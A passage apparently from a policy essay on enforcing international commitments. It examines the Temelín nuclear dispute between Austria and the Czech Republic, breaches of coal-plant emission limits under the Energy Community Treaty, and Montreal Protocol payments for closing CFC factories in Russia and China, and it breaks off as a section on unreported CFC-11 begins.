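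Nobody in the trialogue had the authority to settle a disagreement. The Commission's experts wrote that their role was to help the two sides talk and find solutions, not to evaluate the plant's safety. They called the outcome positive for all 29 issues, although their paper records that Austria still objected on several of the most serious ones.

### The Brussels conclusions

Austria was still blocking the energy chapter in autumn 2001, according to Agence Europe's *Vienna and Prague settle dispute over Temelin* (2001). On 29 November Zeman and Schüssel met again, this time in Brussels. Austria agreed to let the chapter close, and the Czech Republic agreed to meet seven Austrian safety demands, as Nuclear Engineering International's *At last an agreement on Temelin* reported.

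The resulting text, the "Conclusions of the Melk Process and Follow-up", has eight chapters and an annex that sets out the safety measures. FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic*, an entry in a United Nations database of laws, lists the chapters' subjects as an information hotline, early warning, an energy partnership, safety, environmental impact, commercial operation, free movement of goods together with media publicity, and EU enlargement.

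Several bodies were to follow the work. The two governments would continue their expert talks, and the Council's working party would cover Temelín in its peer review of all the applicants. The Czech regulator, SÚJB, reported regularly to the Commission on the plant's construction and start-up. ČEZ had also asked the IAEA, through the regulator, to send a review mission.

Some Austrian politicians wanted to hold out for more. A motion in the Landtag, Lower Austria's provincial parliament, called on the federal government to keep the chapter open until the Czechs had fully corrected the defects. It also demanded a complete study of the "zero option", which meant not running Temelín at all. Waiting for the repairs would have been the safer way to use the veto. But anyone who wanted the zero option was unlikely to find any upgrade sufficient, so the Czechs had reason to doubt that more work would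 ever satisfy Austria.

### The pipes at 28.8 metres

The longest-running technical dispute was over Temelín's high-energy pipes, which contain hot steam or water under great pressure. Steam lines carry steam to the turbine, and feedwater lines bring the water back. On the 28.8-metre level, these pipes run side by side for about 20 metres between the containment wall and their shut-off valves. If one bursts there, the escaping steam can make it lash about, which engineers call pipe whip, and break the others.

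Losing several steam lines at once would cool the reactor abruptly. In a reactor of this type, colder water speeds up the chain reaction, and the sudden cooling also stresses the pressure vessel. Austria wanted to know whether the pipes were restrained or separated well enough for one to burst without breaking the others.

The Czechs answered that they had followed the American approach. They had calculated that stresses along the pipes were very low, so they assumed that a pipe could break only at certain welds, where it passed through the containment or was anchored to the turbine hall, and designed the restraints for breaks there. Tests in January 2001 had confirmed the quality of the equipment. They had set the inspection intervals by calculating how long corrosion and erosion would take to thin the pipes to a critical level.

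This did not fully satisfy the European Commission's experts, who wrote that more evidence was "obviously needed" on what would happen if several lines broke together. The Czechs announced three further measures:

- a broader study of everything that could damage the pipes;
- ultrasonic inspection of the welds by machine, using a method whose reliability they had demonstrated;
- a justification for "break exclusion" in particular compartments.

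Break exclusion means showing that a stretch of pipe is so strong, lightly loaded and well inspected that a break is extremely unlikely. The designer then need not protect the plant against one. Austria had asked what would happen if a pipe burst, and the Czechs were offering to show that it almost certainly wouldn't. That can be a legitimate engineering answer, but it depends on accepting the calculations and inspections behind it, which the Austrian experts did not.

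In their 2001 report on the applicants, the member states' experts gave the pipes a Type I recommendation, the highest priority, and the steam valves a Type II. Austria feared that the valves might stick open if a mixture of steam and water passed through them, while the Czechs said that tests on similar valves had shown they would work.

A year later the Council of the European Union published the peer review, which found that the Czech Republic had dealt adequately with all the recommendations except those on the pipes and the valves. These needed "further attention". The Czechs agreed to report on their final measures, and the working party said it was prepared to review the reports, but it set no deadline for either step. By then the question of the pipes had gone from the trialogue to the Council's experts and back to the Czech authorities, and nobody had ruled on whether the remedy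 was adequate.

### A treaty or a political promise?

Austria tried to put the monitoring of Temelín into a protocol to the Czech accession treaty. A protocol would have been primary law, like the closure dates for Ignalina and Bohunice, and the Commission could have taken the Czech Republic to court for breaking it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*, the EU refused to support this. The treaty has only a joint declaration attached, in which both countries say they intend to abide by the Melk and Brussels texts. Czech safety officials were confident that there would be no more negotiations about the reactors' safety.

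The other members probably had their own reasons to refuse. The peer review had explicitly stated that it transferred no power over nuclear safety from the member states to the EU. A protocol under which one member monitored another's reactor would have set an awkward precedent for every government with nuclear plants near a border.

That left the Brussels conclusions themselves, which Austria regards as a binding treaty and published in its Federal Law Gazette. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, supports this reading up to a point, because it defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that even the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were binding.

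The other reading is that Zeman and Schüssel made a political deal and recorded it. Parts of the text only describe progress, such as better exchange of information and the prospect of more trust. The two countries could also make a more formal agreement when they wanted one. Martin Schmarz, the Czech government's press director, announced plans to discuss with Austria how to ratify a separate protocol on nuclear information (Schmarz, in *The Government has not terminated the Melk Process*). In the same announcement, he said the Czech commission on Temelín's environmental impact was ending but insisted that the wider process was not over.

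I find the Austrian reading more convincing, because the Czech government made specific promises and received something valuable in return. But winning this argument would have helped Austria only if a court would hear the case.

### What Austria could do after May 2004

Once the Czech Republic had joined, Austria could still ask questions, hold expert meetings and complain in public, but it could no longer delay anything the Czech government badly wanted. In the small model, L, the loss from a breach, had shrunk to some bad publicity and a worse relationship with a neighbour.

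The courts offered little more help with enforcement. The Commission can start an infringement procedure only over a breach of EU law, and one member state can take another to the Court of Justice on the same basis. Repeating a bilateral promise in a declaration does not make it EU law. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

Austrian politicians demanded legal action anyway. After the Czech authorities gave Temelín its final building approval, a parliamentary committee proposed a resolution, recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Entschließung*. It asked the government to demand immediate proof that the Czechs had carried out all the outstanding safety measures in the annex to the Brussels conclusions. If the Czechs did not provide it at once, the government was to take every available legal step, above all suing under international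 law for breach of a binding treaty. The resolution did not specify which court should hear the case.

Austrian Chancellor Alfred Gusenbauer and Czech Prime Minister Mirek Topolánek suggested that members of both parliaments form a commission to discuss how far the Czechs had carried out the conclusions. The Czech Government's *Parliamentary Commission Temelin declares its mission completed* (2008) reports that the commission met four times between July 2007 and June 2008. Both sides accepted that a state may choose its own energy policy, and that its neighbours have a legitimate interest in the safety of its reactors. This is roughly how the managerial school would want states to handle a dispute. It kept relations civil but gave Austria no new means of getting work done at the plant.

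### Upper Austria sues the operator

In 2001 the province of Upper Austria sued ČEZ directly in a court in Linz. The province owned farmland with an agricultural school about 60 kilometres from Temelín, and it argued that radiation from the plant, or the risk of it, was a nuisance to its property. The case did not depend on the Melk or Brussels texts, so it avoided the argument over whether they were binding.

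Under the Austrian civil code, a landowner can obtain an order to stop a neighbour's excessive emissions. If the emissions come from an installation with an official permit, however, the landowner can usually claim only damages. Austria's Supreme Court had taken this exception to cover only Austrian permits. Temelín had a Czech permit, so it could face a closure order that an Austrian factory with a permit could not.

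The Linz court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this difference, and on 27 October 2009, in case C-115/08, the Court ruled that it did not. It reasoned that companies running plants in another member state usually come from that state, so treating plants differently by location amounts to discrimination by nationality. Austria argued that it was protecting life, health, property and the environment. The Court replied that the Euratom Treaty already provided a common framework for protecting people from radiation, and that Austria could not justify giving an operator less protection merely because its permit came from another member state. The Linz court had to interpret Austrian law in line with the ruling or, if that proved impossible, set the rule aside.

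The Court's judgment blocked the one lawsuit that might have produced an order against the plant, without deciding whether Temelín's pipes or valves were safe enough. The Court relied partly on a permit from the regulator whose decisions Austria disputed. Austria had therefore lost more than its veto when the Czech Republic joined, because membership also protected ČEZ from discrimination in Austrian courts.

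### Why an upgrade is harder to verify than a closure

When Slovakia prepared to restart Bohunice, the Commission could say within a day that this would break the treaty, because the treaty set a closure date and anyone could find out whether the reactor was running. At Temelín, experts could inspect the same pipes, read the same report and still disagree about whether the Czechs had kept their commitments. They first had to agree on what counted as safe enough, which the term "state of the art" did not define.

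Years of trouble-free operation do not settle such a dispute either, just as a decade without a second Chernobyl was weak evidence for the upgrades of the 1990s. Suppose, for illustration, that Austria puts the chance of a serious pipe break at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the Czechs put it at 1 in 10 million. Two reactors would then have about a 99.5% chance of running for 25 years without a break if Austria is right, and practically a 100% chance if the Czechs are, so a clean record gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

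The parties could have made the promise easier to check by naming a piece of equipment. An inspector can verify "Build a barrier between these pipes by June 2003" almost as easily as a closure, by going to look, whereas a promise to justify break exclusion leaves room for argument over every assumption. But negotiators who name the equipment may choose a worse solution than the engineers would have found, and a barrier can make the pipes behind it harder to inspect.

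Austria and the Czech Republic could also have agreed in advance to be bound by a panel's decision on whether the work was adequate. The Czechs would have had to give the panel the proprietary test data, and Austria would have had to drop its objections if the panel found the plant safe enough. The time to insist on this was before November 2001, while Austria was still blocking the energy chapter.

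## Coal plants under the Energy Community Treaty

The owners of several coal plants in the Western Balkans promised to limit the plants' operating hours. This is much easier to check than the commitment at Temelín, where two governments disagreed about what one of them had promised. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Serbia have all let plants run past their limits, and Montenegro has done so since 2020.

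The Energy Community Treaty of 2005 binds the EU and nine states outside it: Albania, Bosnia, Georgia, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Ukraine. The nine agreed to adopt much of the EU's energy law and some of its environmental law in return for gradual access to the EU's energy market. All nine have also applied for EU membership, which is a separate process. A Secretariat in Vienna monitors compliance, and a Ministerial Council takes the main decisions. Each party has one vote on the Council, according to the Energy Community.

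### Three ways to comply

The Large Combustion Plants Directive, a 2001 EU law, limits how much sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust big power stations may emit. It took effect in the Energy Community on 1 January 2018. Operators of older coal plants could comply in one of three ways.

- *Meet the limits.* The plant had to keep its own emissions within the directive's limits from the first day.
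- *Join a national plan.* Bosnia, Kosovo, North Macedonia and Serbia each drew up a plan for 2018 to 2027 with a ceiling on the combined emissions of all the plants in it. The ceilings fall over time. One plant may emit more than its share if others emit less.
- *Opt out.* The operator declared in writing that it would run the plant for no more than 20,000 hours after 1 January 2018, and not at all after 31 December 2023. It could then keep the plant open only by meeting the stricter limits of a newer law, the Industrial Emissions Directive.

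Balkan Green Energy News reported that the Ministerial Council approved the opt-out for ten units. Pljevlja, Montenegro's only coal plant, received the opt-out in 2016, according to the Energy Community's *Secretariat sends Reasoned Opinion to address non-compliance of TPP Pljevlja* (2023).

A plant that runs without a break uses up 20,000 hours in about two years and three months. Spread over the full six years, the hours allow it to run 38% of the time. An operator could therefore save an old unit for cold winters, which a fixed closing date would not have encouraged. But a country that needed the plant every day would use up the hours early and have to close it while still depending on it.

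### The plants that ran past their hours

According to Balkan Green Energy News, the Secretariat had warned in a report on the first year of the rules that Pljevlja would have to shut in 2020 if it kept running as it had in 2018, and that the fourth unit at Tuzla, in Bosnia, would follow in May 2021.

Bankwatch, a network of environmental campaign groups, calculated from official data that Pljevlja ran for 13,809 hours in 2018 and 2019 and another 7,194 in 2020, a total of 21,003. Montenegro's government said it was negotiating for more time. Balkan Green Energy News reported that the Secretariat's director, Janez Kopač, told the country's parliament that an extension was possible in theory but that he didn't believe it could happen in practice.

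By the early 2023 reporting round, Pljevlja had reached 34,412 hours, according to the Energy Community. Tuzla 4 was at 23,892 and Kakanj 5 at 22,058, both having passed the limit in 2022. That year the parliament of the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, the part of the country where both plants stand, declared that it intended to run them until 1 January 2028. Serbia Energy reported that the Secretariat called this a clear breach.

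### Sulphur dioxide against the ceilings

The national plans have worked no better. Bankwatch compares the four countries' emissions with their ceilings every year, and *SO2 emissions in Western Balkans coal plants six times above limit* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2020) was an early report of the results. Sulphur dioxide, which forms when sulphur in the coal burns, damages the lungs and adds to fine particle pollution.

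| Year | Combined emissions as a multiple of the combined ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Balkan Green Energy News |
| 2022 | 5.6 | Balkan Green Energy News |
| 2023 | 5.7 | Balkan Green Energy News |
| 2024 | 6 | Balkan Green Energy News |
| 2025 | 6.6 | Bankwatch |

Emissions fell 14.5% between 2018 and 2024, but the ceilings fell faster, so emissions rose as a multiple of the ceilings. Bosnia's plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions from 212,840 tonnes in 2024 to 196,940 in 2025, yet went from 11.3 to 12.7 times their ceiling. Serbia's plants emitted 177,756 tonnes in 2025, or 5.1 times what the country's plan allowed.

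Bankwatch's *Western Balkan governments must finally penalise illegal coal pollution* (2026) reports that Bosnia's Ugljevik plant emitted 115,079 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2025, more than in any other year since the rules began, although it has equipment for removing sulphur. Bosnia's figures imply a limit of about 15,500 tonnes for all its plants together, so Ugljevik alone emitted more than seven times the national limit. The other plants together emitted about five times the limit.

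In 2025, the four countries emitted 1.4 times the nitrogen oxides and 2.9 times the dust that their plans allowed. The Bitola plant in North Macedonia released more dust than the 7,094 tonnes permitted for the whole region.

According to Balkan Green Energy News, Bankwatch and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, estimated that these breaches caused almost 12,000 deaths between 2018 and 2020. The estimate could be far from the true number because it depends on models of how pollution spreads and how many people it kills, and because Bankwatch campaigns against coal.

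The emissions figures are firmer. The governments report them every year to the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body. The EEA's *Reported information on large combustion plants under the Energy Community Treaty* (2025) warns that the countries are new to reporting and that data quality should still improve. But errors of a few per cent would not matter much when emissions are six times the ceiling, and governments have little reason to exaggerate their own breaches.

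### How a case proceeds

The Secretariat can open a case itself, as it did over Pljevlja, or act on a complaint. According to the Energy Community's summary, the case over Tuzla 4 and Kakanj 5 began with a complaint in March 2022.

1. On 27 October 2022 the Secretariat sent Bosnia an Opening Letter, which set out the alleged breach and gave the government two months to answer.
2. On 30 March 2026 it sent a Reasoned Opinion, which rejected Bosnia's answer. A state normally has two months to correct the breach at this stage.
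3. On 19 June 2026 it sent a Reasoned Request, which asked the Ministerial Council for a decision.
4. On 30 November 2026 the Council, meeting in Vienna, found Bosnia in breach under Article 91 of the treaty.

Before the ministers decide, an Advisory Committee of five independent lawyers gives its opinion. In the cases before the ministers in December 2025, the EU planned to vote for a finding of breach only if the committee supported the Secretariat, according to the Council of the European Union.

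The Bosnian case took more than four and a half years from complaint to finding, and nearly three and a half of those passed between the first letter and the second. According to the Secretariat's own summary, the facts had not changed since it opened the case, so it was not waiting for new evidence.

When the ministers find a breach, they tell the state to comply. In another Bosnian case, for example, a decision required Bosnia to correct the breach immediately and report on its progress during 2026 (Energy Community, 2025). If Bosnia had not complied by 1 July, the Secretariat could return to the ministers under Article 92. The ministers can then declare the breach "serious and persistent" and suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

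### Why no fine follows

The Court of Justice can fine an EU member that ignores its rulings. The Energy Community has no such court, and its treaty does not let its ministers impose fines.

National authorities could fine the plant operators, but Bankwatch's *Comply or Close* (2026) found that the authorities had fined none of them for these breaches in eight years. The authorities often have close ties to the operators. For example, the Federation's government owns more than 90% of Elektroprivreda BiH, the utility that runs Tuzla and Kakanj, so a fine would reduce the value of its own company.

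Serbia's courts have gone further than its government in enforcing emission limits. In 2023 RERI, an environmental law group, won a ruling ordering the state utility, EPS, to bring its sulphur dioxide emissions below the limits. EPS has not obeyed, and RERI has waited two years for the court to decide on penalties, according to Mašina's *Termoelektrane u Srbiji i BiH krše međunarodne obaveze* (2026).

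Bosnia appears to be the only state that has lost rights under Article 92, and it has lost them twice, first for failing to adopt EU gas law. The ministers found a breach in 2013 and declared it serious and persistent in 2014, according to the Energy Community. In 2015 they took away some of Bosnia's voting rights and stopped refunding its delegates' travel expenses, Balkan Green Energy News reported. They suspended these measures in 2016, after Bosnian officials had agreed on how to proceed, and reintroduced them in April 2017 when the agreement fell through. They also invited the EU to suspend its financial support for Bosnia's energy sector, according to the Energy Community.

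In December 2020 the ministers barred Bosnia from decisions on the budget and on enforcement for two years. Energy Community's *Ministerial Council adopts measures against Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021) reports that the reasons included Bosnia's failure to comply with the same package of gas law, as well as with electricity law and limits on sulphur in fuels. Bosnia still had not complied seven years after the first finding, despite an earlier round of sanctions. A third round, over coal plants, seems unlikely to do much better.

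In the small model, a promisor complies if the probability of detection (p) times the penalty (L) exceeds the cost of compliance (C). The coal plants' operating hours are public, so p is close to 1, but the penalty is only the loss of a few votes and some travel reimbursements. The Pljevlja plant can generate about 225 megawatts. By early 2023 it had run 14,412 hours beyond its limit, which at an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour could have earned up to €162 million, before the cost of coal and wages. Better monitoring cannot close a gap that large, because p can hardly rise any further.

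Bankwatch wants the treaty to include "dissuasive penalties for breaches". The states that would have to pay these penalties would probably also have to vote for them, which may be why the main proposal for changing the treaty's environmental law would update and widen the rules instead. The Council of the EU's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* sets out the amendments, which would extend the rules to areas such as water policy. States that already ignore the limits on sulphur would then be subject to more rules.

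### Has outside pressure done more?

All nine states want things from the EU that the treaty does not provide, above all money and membership. In principle, these are much larger rewards than a vote in the Ministerial Council, and the EU can still withhold them.

The Energy Community Secretariat scores each state on how far it has implemented Energy Community law, but it has not used these scores very effectively on coal. In the 2025 report, Serbia's score rose from 55% to 63%, the best in the Western Balkans, while Bosnia came last of all with 26% (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). The Secretariat escalated its case over Serbia's emissions the same year. Because the scores cover everything from gas storage to electricity trading, a government can make up for illegal coal plants with progress elsewhere.

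Montenegro is the candidate closest to joining the EU, yet its Pljevlja coal plant used up its permitted operating hours more than five years ago. The plant has been retrofitted and spent much of 2025 offline, but Bankwatch found no evidence that it now meets the stricter emission limits. The prospect of membership may have encouraged the retrofit, but it evidently wasn't enough to make the government stop running the plant in the meantime.

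In June 2026, Bankwatch was still calling on the EU to make its funding depend on compliance. Kosovo wants the Commission to step in over a different breach. In December 2025, the ministers told Serbia to unblock an electricity link with Kosovo by 1 July 2026. Albeu's *Kurti calls for EU response on interconnection* reports that Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, says Serbia missed the deadline and has asked the Commission to take concrete steps. He made the request at a summit on the EU's Growth Plan, which offers the region money for reforms.

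The EU's carbon border charge has more force because it applies without a case-by-case vote. Since 1 January 2026 the EU has charged for the carbon dioxide emitted in producing imported electricity and several other imported goods, so that foreign producers face costs similar to those of EU producers. Bosnia's trade minister, Staša Košarac, called the charge a significant challenge for the country's electricity exports and said Bosnia was working on its own emissions trading system, according to ATV's *Košarac*.

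Suppose generating a megawatt-hour of coal power emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and the charge is €70 a tonne. In autumn 2026 Elektroprivreda BiH was selling power to domestic businesses for €123 to €129 per megawatt-hour. If it exported at similar prices, the charge would take more than half the sale price. In the model, this lowers C, because a utility gains less by keeping an illegal plant open. But the charge applies only to exports, so a plant that mainly serves its own country is still worth running.

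The charge also won't reduce people's exposure to sulphur dioxide unless it leads plants to burn less coal. Sulphur filters don't remove carbon dioxide, so a plant with filters pays as much at the border as one without. Balkan Green Energy News (2024) reported that in December 2024 the Secretariat suggested pollution equipment for large combustion plants was not financially viable, partly because of the coming charge. The charge therefore favours closing plants over cleaning them up. Coal-fired generation has fallen in Bosnia, North Macedonia and Serbia, but Bankwatch dates the decline to "recent years", so the charge can't have started it.

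The EU offered to exempt states from the charge on electricity if they joined their electricity markets to its own, which is known as market coupling. In July 2024 Artur Lorkowski, Kopač's successor as director of the Secretariat, warned that further delays in adopting the necessary laws put the exemption at risk, according to EIN Presswire's *Informal Ministerial Council convenes to drive electricity market integration*. No state was ready in time, and the EU applied the charge. Two weeks before the charge began, Serbia had become the first state to reach the stage at which its preparations are checked, as Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbia is first Energy Community contracting party to enter verification phase* (2025) reported.

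Unlike with the reactor grants, the EU holds back a valuable reward here until it has verified the work. However, coupling depends on electricity market rules, so a state could probably complete it while its coal plants emitted five times as much sulphur dioxide as they should.

### The governments' defence

The governments mainly argue that they need the power. Sanel Buljubašić, the head of Elektroprivreda BiH, said in Forbes BiH's *Buljubašić* (2026) that he would never say Bosnia should give up coal. He said that consumption by households and other customers on regulated supply had risen by 18% in about ten years, while the country was far behind in building renewable power. He thought that even the 2050 target for leaving coal might need extending.

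Jobs are another concern, which the campaigners partly share. Bankwatch criticised Montenegro's government for not saying how it would support Pljevlja's workers, and now warns that coal generation is declining without a plan to soften the effects on coal regions. Filters are also expensive, and the Secretariat itself has doubts about whether they are worth the money.

These are good reasons for a slower timetable, but the governments already had one. The ministers approved the opt-outs more than a year before the hours started counting and seven years before the last date for closure. The Secretariat warned in 2019 that some plants would use up their hours early. A government that could not replace a plant in time could have run it less to save hours for the winters. Serbia Energy reported that Montenegro did without Pljevlja from 1 April to 24 June 2021. Spring is an easy season for a country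 with a lot of hydropower, so this doesn't prove that Montenegro could manage without the plant all year, but it suggests that the plant did not have to run around the clock.

The Ugljevik coal plant has filters but is still the region's largest source of sulphur dioxide, so the cost of filters explains less of the pollution than it seems to.

The treaty can also allow for a real emergency. In December 2025 the ministers agreed that Ukraine could keep running the plants in its national plan while martial law lasted, until the end of 2028 at the latest, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Mykola Kolisnyk on the Results of the Energy Community Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025). Unlike Ukraine, the Federation's parliament announced a new date without obtaining the ministers' agreement.

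### The position at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026 the ministers also found that Serbia had broken the treaty by continuing to run its Morava plant. EPS announced in 2024 that it would mothball Morava and another old plant, Kolubara, as a strategic reserve, but Mašina reports that EPS keeps postponing Morava's official shutdown. According to RERI, no state has officially closed any of the units that opted out, almost three years after they could last lawfully run without meeting the stricter limits.

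The ministers found Bosnia and North Macedonia in breach of their national plans in 2023. According to RERI, Serbia's emissions case has moved more slowly because Serbia got more time to show results from its investment in sulphur removal. Those results have been disappointing. When the national plans end in 2027, every plant in them will have to meet its own emission limits, and governments will no longer be able to offset a dirty plant against a cleaner one.

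## Paying for factory closures under the Montreal Protocol

In the Energy Community, a state that keeps an illegal coal plant running risks losing a few votes and some travel money. A state can lose far more under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its losses can include payments for closing its factories, as well as trade in these chemicals with nearly every other country.

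The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons in fire extinguishers. Both drift up and destroy ozone. Officials measure these chemicals in ODP tonnes, a substance's weight multiplied by how much ozone it destroys compared with the same weight of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs.

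The first version of the treaty was fairly weak. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999), developed countries promised to halve their CFC production and use by 1999, while developing countries could increase theirs for a time before taking on commitments. The treaty included no international monitoring and no money for poorer countries. Governments soon tightened the terms, requiring developed countries to stop making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses, and developing countries to stop by 2010. In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for phase-outs in poorer ones. A single funding round came to $573 million, according to CSRwire's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*.

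### Why it paid to join

Article 4 of the treaty bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-member states. The ban also covers some goods that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

How much this hurts an outsider depends on how many others have joined. Suppose that a state saves 30 by staying out and keeping its CFCs, and would lose 50 if it could not trade in these goods with anyone. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, the ban costs it 50*s*, so joining pays when

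50*s* > 30, or *s* > 0.6.

A treaty with few members has little effect on such a state. Once members make up more than 60% of its market, the state is better off joining, and its joining makes staying out worse for the rest. By the end of 1999, the Protocol had 172 parties.

Members also find this threat easier to carry out than most, because refusing an outsider's CFCs protects their own producers from a competitor. By contrast, a donor that withholds a repair grant may be left with a dangerous reactor next door.

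The ban alone doesn't explain the treaty's membership, because the Fund began at about the same time. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* calls access to the Fund a major impetus for China's ratification. In the example, the Fund's money lowers the 30 while the ban raises the other side, and nobody has a clean way to separate the two effects.

### Russia reports itself

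Under the Protocol's non-compliance procedure, a member that expects to miss a deadline can report itself. The Implementation Committee, a small group of member states, examines the case and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all members.

In May 1995 the Russian government asked for four more years to end its production and use of the chemicals. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined it in warning that they might not meet their obligations. *Decision VII/18*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, records that Russia was in compliance in 1995 and that the parties expected a breach in 1996. The parties asked for annual reports and more detail on the phase-out plan, and they recommended international aid. They made payment depend on settling any questions about Russia's reports or actions with the committee. Russia could keep exporting to other developed members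 among the former Soviet republics, provided it prevented them from reselling the chemicals.

The formal finding of non-compliance came a year later, in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*. In 1998 the parties set out benchmarks that Russia had accepted, listed in UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Russia was to use no more than 6,280 ODP tonnes of CFCs and 960 of halons in 1999, and to stop producing both by 1 June 2000. As long as it worked towards and met these targets, the parties would treat it like a member in good standing and it would keep receiving aid. If it failed, they would consider measures under Article 4 to cut off its trade in these substances, which would have put Russia in much the same position as a non-member. Russia would have lost export sales, which made up about 27% of its output in 1997.

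Russia missed its benchmarks for 1999 and 2000. UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* notes this, thanks Russia for closing its CFC production from 20 December 2000 and recommends more aid. The parties imposed no trade measures. By the time they met, Russia had stopped production, and a trade ban would have punished it just after it had done what they wanted. Still, another government reading the decision could reasonably conclude that it could miss a deadline by six months without penalty.

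They were lenient again after Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to a state that had not joined the relevant amendments. HCFCs are less harmful chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses. The export broke the trade ban, but UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* says no further action was necessary because Russia had since introduced measures to comply.

### Seven factories and two payments

The money to close Russia's factories came from outside the Multilateral Fund, which supports only developing countries. The World Bank, an international lender owned by governments, collected $19 million from ten countries. It planned to add about $8 million from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. Under the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), $24.7 million of the planned $27 million would go to the seven companies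 that made CFCs and halons, in return for permanently closing their production lines.

Bulgaria got its repair grant from the Nuclear Safety Account before it had closed any reactors. The Russian companies would get 30% of their money once all seven had signed agreements, and the other 70% once inspectors had verified that all seven had closed their factories. An earlier draft had three payments, of 25%, 65% and 10%. Dropping the last payment left the Bank with no money to withhold after closure, but the Russian government still had to repay the money if any factory failed to close or if anyone in Russia later resumed production.

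Making every company's money depend on the other six has an obvious danger. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of closing on time, independently of the others. For a company that has closed on time itself, the chance that the other six have done so too is

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74,

so it still faces a 26% risk of waiting for its money. The advantage is that no company could take its compensation while a rival expanded to serve its customers. The government could also force a straggler to close, and it had to ban production before the grant took effect.

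That power mattered because Russia's earlier controls had been weak. The government gave each factory a yearly production quota, but in 1997 the Chimprom plant in Volgograd made 7,023 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 against a quota of 5,000. The government had approved the excess from a federal reserve.

### What counted as closure

Each company wrote a closure plan with help from consultants. The plan listed the equipment to be shut down and stated whether the company would destroy each critical piece, store it, reuse it for another product, or disable it and leave it in place. The Bank did not insist on destruction, which would have been the safest proof of closure but would have wasted equipment that a chemical company could use elsewhere.

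An independent consulting firm did the inspecting. A panel of three experts chosen by the donors, with a chairman, had to approve its report on every factory before the Bank released the final payment. The planned checks included:

- sampling storage tanks to see whether the vapour pressure matched the supposed contents;
- searching tank cars and trucks for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the main raw materials for CFCs;
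- comparing deliveries of raw materials with production and shipping records;
- checking the seals on disabled equipment;
- interviewing staff in production, purchasing and accounts.

These checks support one another. A manager can falsify a production record, but a factory that secretly makes CFCs still has to buy the ingredients. The Bank also planned unannounced visits and five years of monitoring after closure.

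The programme ran late. The Bank had hoped to put the grant into effect by September 1999 and complete the closures by July 2000, but Russia did not sign the agreement, by then for $26.2 million, until 25 October 2000, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. The production ban, which the government had set for July, took effect on 20 December.

Meanwhile, the factories made as much as they could sell. Output rose from 14,196 ODP tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004). Customers had good reason to stock up before the ban, and in 1999 the government had granted extra quotas for building up reserves. A payment for closing on a certain date does not limit production before that date. Separate payments for meeting the 1999 and 2000 benchmarks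 might have prevented some of this increase.

The factories had permanently closed their production capacity by mid-2001. The final payment, which edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* puts at $17.3 million, was 70% of $24.7 million. In UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*, the parties noted that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed it no longer made or used CFCs or halons.

Another part of the same Russian programme shows the risk of providing equipment before a company stops using CFCs. The GEF paid for new machinery so that Altaivitaminy, which made medical sprays, could stop using them. The company installed the machinery but failed to pay its own share of the conversion and said it would keep using CFCs for the time being. World Bank staff were left arguing that Russia should return at least part of the money.

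### China's yearly payments

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million, in yearly instalments, to end its production of CFCs. National output had to stay below a ceiling that fell over time, and the government divided the permitted amount among the factories as quotas. The World Bank managed the programme for the Fund (World Bank 2014).

The Fund had previously financed individual projects, such as converting a single factory. The study of China's compliance found that paying for a whole sector worked far better because it closed major loopholes. Most obviously, a government can take money for closing one factory while another expands. Under a national ceiling, that expansion puts the next payment at risk.

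Yearly tranches also limit what each side can lose. Russia's companies had to close completely before they received most of their money, whereas China could collect payments as it made progress, and the Fund never had much more than a year's payment at risk. A later agreement on HCFCs, published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, shows how strict the Fund's conditions became. The country must satisfy them at least eight weeks before the Fund's committee meets to release a tranche, and it must accept independent checks of the converted factories and its national consumption.

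China closed its CFC plants in 2007, more than two years before the treaty required it, as Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert* recounts. China's foam makers cut their use of CFC-11 from 12,071 ODP tonnes in 2001 to a reported zero in 2008, according to World Bank project data.

The Fund made a larger deal with China in 2013, promising up to $380 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). China also had to retire idle capacity. IISD (2013) reports that factories receiving the money are barred from switching to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the Protocol does not control. A factory that switched would keep its equipment and skills, and inspectors would find it harder to tell permitted output from illegal output.

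### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The non-compliance procedure starts from what governments report, and the Protocol gives no international body the right to search a country for undeclared factories. The first sign of illegal production came from atmospheric measurements.

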